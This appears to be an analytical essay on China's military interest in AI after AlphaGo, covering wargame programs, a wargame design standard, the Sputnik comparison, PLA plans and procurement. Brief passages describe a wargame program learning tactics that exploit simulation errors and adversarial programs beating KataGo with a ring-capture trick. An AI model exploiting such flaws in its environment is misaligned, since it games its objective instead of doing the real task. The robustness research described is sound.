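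WarGraph thus probably got two more matches right than its best rivals. Its score of 20 out of 22 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71 to 99 per cent. That score also came from the best of several training settings, and with the worst it got 18 right, the same as the best rivals. The study is better evidence of the shortage of data. AlphaGo's value network had millions of games to learn from, while WarGraph, published in 2025, had 108 matches for training and testing together.

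### Language models join the game

Large language models may ease this shortage because they have already learned from vast amounts of text. In 2025 Kaixuan Xu and colleagues at CASIA presented DipLLM, a language model further trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven players write orders in secret and reveal them together. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, which breaks an enormous number of combinations into a series of small decisions. It outplayed Cicero, an earlier program from the American company Meta, using 1.5 per cent of the training data Cicero needed. This is progress on handling simultaneous orders and many units, but Diplomacy lacks dice and hidden pieces, two of the features that separate wargames from Go.

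Chinese wargame designers are now accommodating language models. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society that runs the national tournament, published a technical standard, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*. Under the standard, a wargame should describe the battle to a language model in words and simplified pictures, and turn the model's written orders into moves. It should also accept late answers, because large models take time to respond. This delay is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will make command faster. The standard's stated uses are defence education, rescue drills and business simulation, but CASIA proposed it and a unit of the National University of Defense Technology helped draft it. It sets out how to connect a model to a wargame but contains no evidence of how well models play.

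The PLA was expanding its use of wargames at the time. In December 2025 a state television report on the news site Huanqiu described 20 military units and schools demonstrating wargames at Xuchang, in Henan province, and called 2025 the first year of large-scale trials across the forces. The designers follow a principle of "one battle, one game", writing detailed rules for each operation. This may help officers prepare for a particular fight, but a learning program may play badly when the rules change. The national tournament that December included an event for people and programs working together.

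### From winning a wargame to commanding

In 2020 Hu and Qi Dawei asked in the title of an article how far it was from games to operational command. A program that beats good players has shown that it can choose effective actions under one set of rules and in the scenarios it has met. Command also requires someone to decide what the operation is for, and a general has to judge whether taking a hill is worth losing a battalion. Under the wargame standard, systems display points for captured objectives, surviving units and combat, and a program can add these up because a designer has already fixed what each is worth.

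The simulation may also be wrong. If its designers overrate a missile's accuracy, a program will learn tactics that depend on the error, and more training will make it better at exploiting it. The PLA's shortage of combat data makes such mistakes harder to catch. 張 raises this risk, but also treats Prophet's 2017 victory as evidence that the program could work out where Taiwanese warships were hiding. That victory came in a tactical land game, so it is very weak evidence for the claim. Yin and colleagues add that broken bridges, bad weather, low morale or unexpected reinforcements can upset a strategy that did not allow for them, and that few researchers had studied this problem in wargames.

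Strong programs have shown serious weaknesses even in Go, where the rules are exact. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, though amateurs could beat it. Its main tactic was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. A strong human amateur learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help.

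Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024, including further training against such attacks and a different type of network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo would still defeat almost anyone who played it in the ordinary way, as people do in tournaments. In war, the enemy would have a strong reason to search for such a flaw, and perhaps years to find it.

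## Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment? Dates, plans and purchases

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victories had helped persuade politicians to invest. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated the newspaper's comparison with Sputnik that month, and CNAS (2017), the think tank where Kania worked, published an article making the same comparison in August. Both relied on the Times and added no evidence for the claim. Quartz noted that the Times had not named the professors.

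Later writers disagreed about which match was China's Sputnik moment. Gregory Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, written in late 2017, chose Lee Sedol's 2016 defeat. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in his book *AI Superpowers*, and James Johnson, in The Conversation, both chose Ke Jie's 2017 defeat when they wrote about it in 2018. Only Lee Sedol's defeat is a serious candidate, because Ke's came too late to have started the State Council's AI plan. Ke lost his last game less than eight weeks before the State Council issued the plan. Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI in the government's annual work report that March, and on 24 May, the day after Ke's first loss, a Chinese science news site reported that the science ministry was adding "AI 2.0" to its list of national megaprojects.

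These writers were mainly explaining a national plan for research and industry. Allen thought AlphaGo had also shown the Chinese that AI would decide military superiority, but named only the national plan as a result. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, was more cautious, writing that Lee's defeat appeared to have catalysed the plan "in part" and "might be characterized" as a Sputnik moment. *Battlefield Singularity* does not use the phrase, but claims that the match captured the PLA's imagination. That claim is different, because AlphaGo could have helped to produce an industrial plan without changing how the PLA prepared for war.

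### What Sputnik did in the United States

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. In February 1958 the American government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to fund military technology. In July Congress passed the law creating the space agency NASA, and in August it passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Allen explains that Americans reacted this way because they learned at the same time that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it.

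The American case suggests four tests for a Sputnik moment: the feat surprises people, it convinces them that a rival is ahead, new institutions or money follow, and the country changes direction. A country doesn't have to start from nothing to meet these tests. The United States was already working on satellites in 1957 and launched its first less than four months after Sputnik. Earlier Chinese work on military AI therefore doesn't by itself rule out a Sputnik moment, but the match must have made that work larger, faster or different to count as one.

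AlphaGo surprised experts, who as recently as 2014 had expected a program to need another decade to beat the best Go players. It is less clear that the match convinced China that a rival was ahead. Kania called AlphaGo a high-profile demonstration of American AI, although DeepMind was based in London. She also reported that a Chinese team had planned to challenge AlphaGo with its own program but apparently never managed to. In other fields, Chinese researchers had reasons for confidence. They had been publishing more papers on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, said that its software had surpassed humans at recognizing spoken Chinese in 2015.

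The military comparison is even weaker. Soviet engineers had built Sputnik's rocket as an intercontinental missile, so the launch was evidence that the Soviet Union could strike American cities. AlphaGo was not a weapon or part of one, and DeepMind reportedly insisted on a ban on military use of its research when Google bought it. To judge whether American forces were ahead in AI, Chinese officers had to look at what the Pentagon was doing.

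### What was under way before the match

Kania's notes to *Battlefield Singularity* supply most of the military dates in this table.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Pang Hongliang publishes a book on intelligentized warfare |
| 2006 | Liu Zhong's team begins work on smarter command software |
| 2012 | The Academy of Military Science's press publishes a book that foresees AI in command and control |
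| January 2015 | The Pentagon's Robert Work explains the Third Offset strategy to American allies |
| April 2015 | Beijing hosts a first forum on intelligent command and control |
| May 2015 | The Made in China 2025 plan covers robotics, intelligent manufacturing and self-driving cars |
| December 2015 | Some PLA units have Liu's new system |
| 28 January 2016 | *PLA Daily* publishes Pang's article on an "intelligentized military revolution" |
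| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese ministries and agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| August 2016 | The Joint Staff Department cites AlphaGo; a national science plan calls for progress in AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes an American plan for AI research |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan |
| October 2017 | Xi calls for faster military intelligentization |

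The book by Pang, a professor at the National Defense University, shows that the idea of intelligentized war is more than a decade older than AlphaGo's victory. In January 2016 he wrote in an article that the new military revolution was dawning. The article appeared on the day *Nature* published DeepMind's paper, so it can hardly have been a response to AlphaGo. Kania cites it as an example of how closely PLA researchers followed American strategy.

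Major General Wang Kebin held a similar view, which is stronger evidence of PLA thinking than one professor's enthusiasm. He directed the department of the former General Staff that managed the PLA's adoption of information technology. In 2015 he wrote in *China Military Science* that this process had three stages: digitalization, networking and intelligentization. The same journal reported on the AlphaGo workshop a year later. When the workshop's participants discussed intelligentized command, they were using a concept that already had a place in the PLA's plans.

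Liu Zhong's software is the strongest evidence against crediting AlphaGo with the PLA's interest in AI command. Liu is an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology, where his laboratory spent almost ten years trying to add AI and automation to the PLA's command systems so that staffs could plan and decide faster. In late December 2015, about ten weeks before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Chinese state media celebrated the software as an "external brain" for commanders. Yuan Yi also praised Liu's work in the 2017 article that hailed AlphaGo as a turning point.

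State media wrote about Liu's system to praise a model scientist, and Kania found no detailed information about what the software could do or how much AI it contained. It may have been an ordinary planning tool with a few automated functions. Even so, the PLA had paid for a long project on AI in command and had given the product to units, at least as an experiment, before any program had beaten one of the world's top Go players.

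### The Third Offset and Deep Green

The Third Offset was a Pentagon strategy for regaining a technological lead over China and Russia. One motive, according to Sadler (2016) in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, was that competitors were catching up in precision weapons, the technology behind the previous American lead. By November 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was describing the strategy's main parts as learning machines, cooperation between humans and machines, machine assistance for soldiers, mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and autonomous weapons.

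For the PLA, the Third Offset was much closer to Sputnik than a Go match was. The strategy came from the military that the PLA regards as its most powerful likely opponent, and it named AI as the means of staying ahead. It also explains the fear of a "generational gap" with American forces in the 2016 workshop summary. AlphaGo alone cannot explain that fear, because a Go program is not evidence of how an army is equipped. Johnson's article calls Ke's defeat a Sputnik moment, but it also says that assessments of American military programmes, in particular the Third Offset, heavily influenced China's approach.

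Chinese writers continued to treat the Third Offset as the standard to meet. After the United States published its 2018 defence strategy, Li Minghai wrote on Huanqiu that the American military led in intelligentized war. Li described the Third Offset as a way to build AI into the Pentagon's combat networks and set the rules for winning the next war. Li thought the PLA had to "overtake on the bend", a Chinese phrase for passing a rival while the technology is changing.

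DARPA's earlier Deep Green project better explains the kind of command software that Chinese researchers wanted. In the planned system, a commander would sketch a course of action on a screen, and a module called Blitzkrieg would simulate many ways the battle might go. Another module, Crystal Ball, would compare these simulations with reports from the real battle, estimate which outcomes were becoming more likely, and warn the commander when to prepare a new option. The Joint Staff Department's 2016 request for help with planning and decisions resembles Deep Green far more than it does a program that plays one side of a game by itself.

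Before AlphaGo, DARPA had already drawn an analogy between board games and command by naming its Deep Green project after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chinese interest in the project was real and lasting enough that an academic from the National Defense University asked Kania about it directly. Hu Xiaofeng, whose article on humans and machines came out soon after the Seoul match, lectured on Deep Green that July. Deep Green and AlphaGo probably reinforced each other for Hu, since Deep Green described a job for a machine in a headquarters and AlphaGo suggested that new methods might finally be able to do it.

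### The plans that followed

China's first AI plan after the match, the three-year "Internet Plus" plan, came out ten weeks later, in May 2016. It set a target for an AI industry worth billions of yuan by 2018 and called for shared infrastructure and research platforms. But the State Council had already listed AI among its Internet Plus priorities in July 2015, and Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, had been lobbying for a state-backed "China Brain" project since that year. AlphaGo probably did not cause the plan, though it may have made it easier to promote.

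The later plans fit the Sputnik claim better. In August 2016 the national science and technology plan called for progress in AI but made megaprojects only of other fields, including big data and intelligent manufacturing. By May 2017 AI had its own megaproject, and by July it had a national plan with targets up to 2030. Kania found it striking that AI rose so quickly from one item among many to a national priority, and the professors' account would explain the speed.

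American plans may also have influenced the decision to add AI 2.0. The Obama administration published a strategy for AI research and a report on preparing for AI in October 2016, and a report on AI and the economy in December. All three came out between China's August plan and that decision. Kania suggests that Chinese leaders interpreted AlphaGo in light of these documents, as one more sign of an American lead. On this account, it is impossible to say how much of the Chinese plan AlphaGo caused, because the match and the American plans each made the other more alarming.

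China had experienced a foreign shock of this kind before. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American spying in China. Within months, Xi and other leaders met the physicist Pan Jianwei and watched a demonstration of quantum communication, which is meant to prevent anyone from secretly intercepting messages. Chinese official media later named Snowden and Pan as the two main characters in the "drama" of the country's quantum programme. Snowden's leaks concerned a direct threat to Chinese security, and quantum communication was an obvious response. The link between AlphaGo and the 2017 plan is less direct, and the main witnesses to it are anonymous.

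At least 15 government bodies had a part in carrying out the 2017 plan, and provinces and cities wrote plans of their own. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes the enthusiasm around the plan, with AI conferences in the leading cities and technology companies eager to show off self-driving cars. Its best-known figure, one trillion yuan (about $150 billion), is a target for the size of the AI industry in 2030, not a sum the state promised to spend. Allen noted at the time that Beijing had not announced the total funding.

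The plan called for the armed forces to use AI to support command decisions, in defence equipment and in "military deduction" (军事推演), a term that covers wargaming and simulation. Officers had discussed these uses after the match, which is the best evidence of a connection between AlphaGo and national policy on military AI. But Hu and Liu had been working on wargames and command software for years, and the uses in the plan could just as easily have come from their work, or from the Joint Staff Department's article, as from the discussion of Go.

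China also created military institutions in these years, though none closely matches ARPA. The nearest is the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which Kania compares to DARPA. It was part of the reform that Xi announced before the Seoul match. In January 2017 the party set up a commission on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Xi headed the commission, which covers far more than AI.

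Xi's speech in October 2017, 19 months after the match, gave military intelligentization the approval of the PLA's commander-in-chief. This was an important change in its status but not a change of direction, since Wang had named intelligentization as the next stage in 2015. For national AI policy, the match passes the four tests only in part, and it was probably one cause of a real acceleration. For the PLA, it passes the test of surprise but does poorly on the other three.

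### What the PLA bought and fielded

Purchases could still show an effect that plans and speeches do not. If AlphaGo had redirected the PLA toward machine command, contracts for command software and AI wargames should account for much of its AI spending. In 2017 Kania could not credibly estimate the PLA's total spending on AI, but listed projects it was funding, including AI to help fighter pilots plan and make decisions in combat.

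For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched some 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. From these they estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. It also bought command software, but this was not a main focus.

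These results are evidence against a large AlphaGo effect, but they are not decisive. Public records leave out secret contracts, and a command system is more likely to be secret than a maintenance tool. The PLA's own institutes also build software that never appears in a tender, as Liu's laboratory did. Procurement notices list the product and the supplier but not the reason for the purchase, so even a long list of contracts for AI wargames would not distinguish the influence of AlphaGo from that of Deep Green.

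By the mid-2020s the PLA was buying AI on a larger scale. Another CSET study, published in 2025, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, but it used a different method from the earlier study, so the two totals do not measure growth. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. It also described a planning system built on DeepSeek by researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This is close to the rapid comparison of plans that officers wanted in 2016, but the claim comes from the researchers themselves and does not show that any headquarters uses the system.

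There is little public evidence that the PLA has put AI in charge of operational command. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it, although theorists saw a rare chance to leap ahead of their adversaries. CSET found the same optimism in Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, but it also collected Chinese experts' accounts of the technical obstacles. The Pentagon's 2025 report still describes intelligentized warfare as a future development. Building a reliable command system takes much longer than the few days officers needed to begin discussing AlphaGo, because it requires data, testing and commanders who trust it.

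### A phrase with a purpose

The Sputnik comparison has always been partly an argument about government spending. Allen used it to criticise the Trump administration for proposing a 10 per cent cut in the National Science Foundation's AI budget, and warned that the United States might fall behind if it waited for a Sputnik moment of its own. The story that AlphaGo had spurred China into action was useful to Americans who wanted more money for research, whether or not it was accurate.

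The Sputnik comparison also suited people in China. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng argues that international capital and China's development-minded state have come to talk about AI in similar terms, while the politics of AI varies with local policy, the economics of the industry and the people involved. A Sputnik moment is a convenient story for both groups because it presents a choice about investment as a national emergency. It also hides the years of earlier work by people such as Pang and Liu, because it implies that nobody in China took AI seriously before AlphaGo.

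In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". This reversed the AlphaGo comparison, because the United States was now the country taken by surprise.
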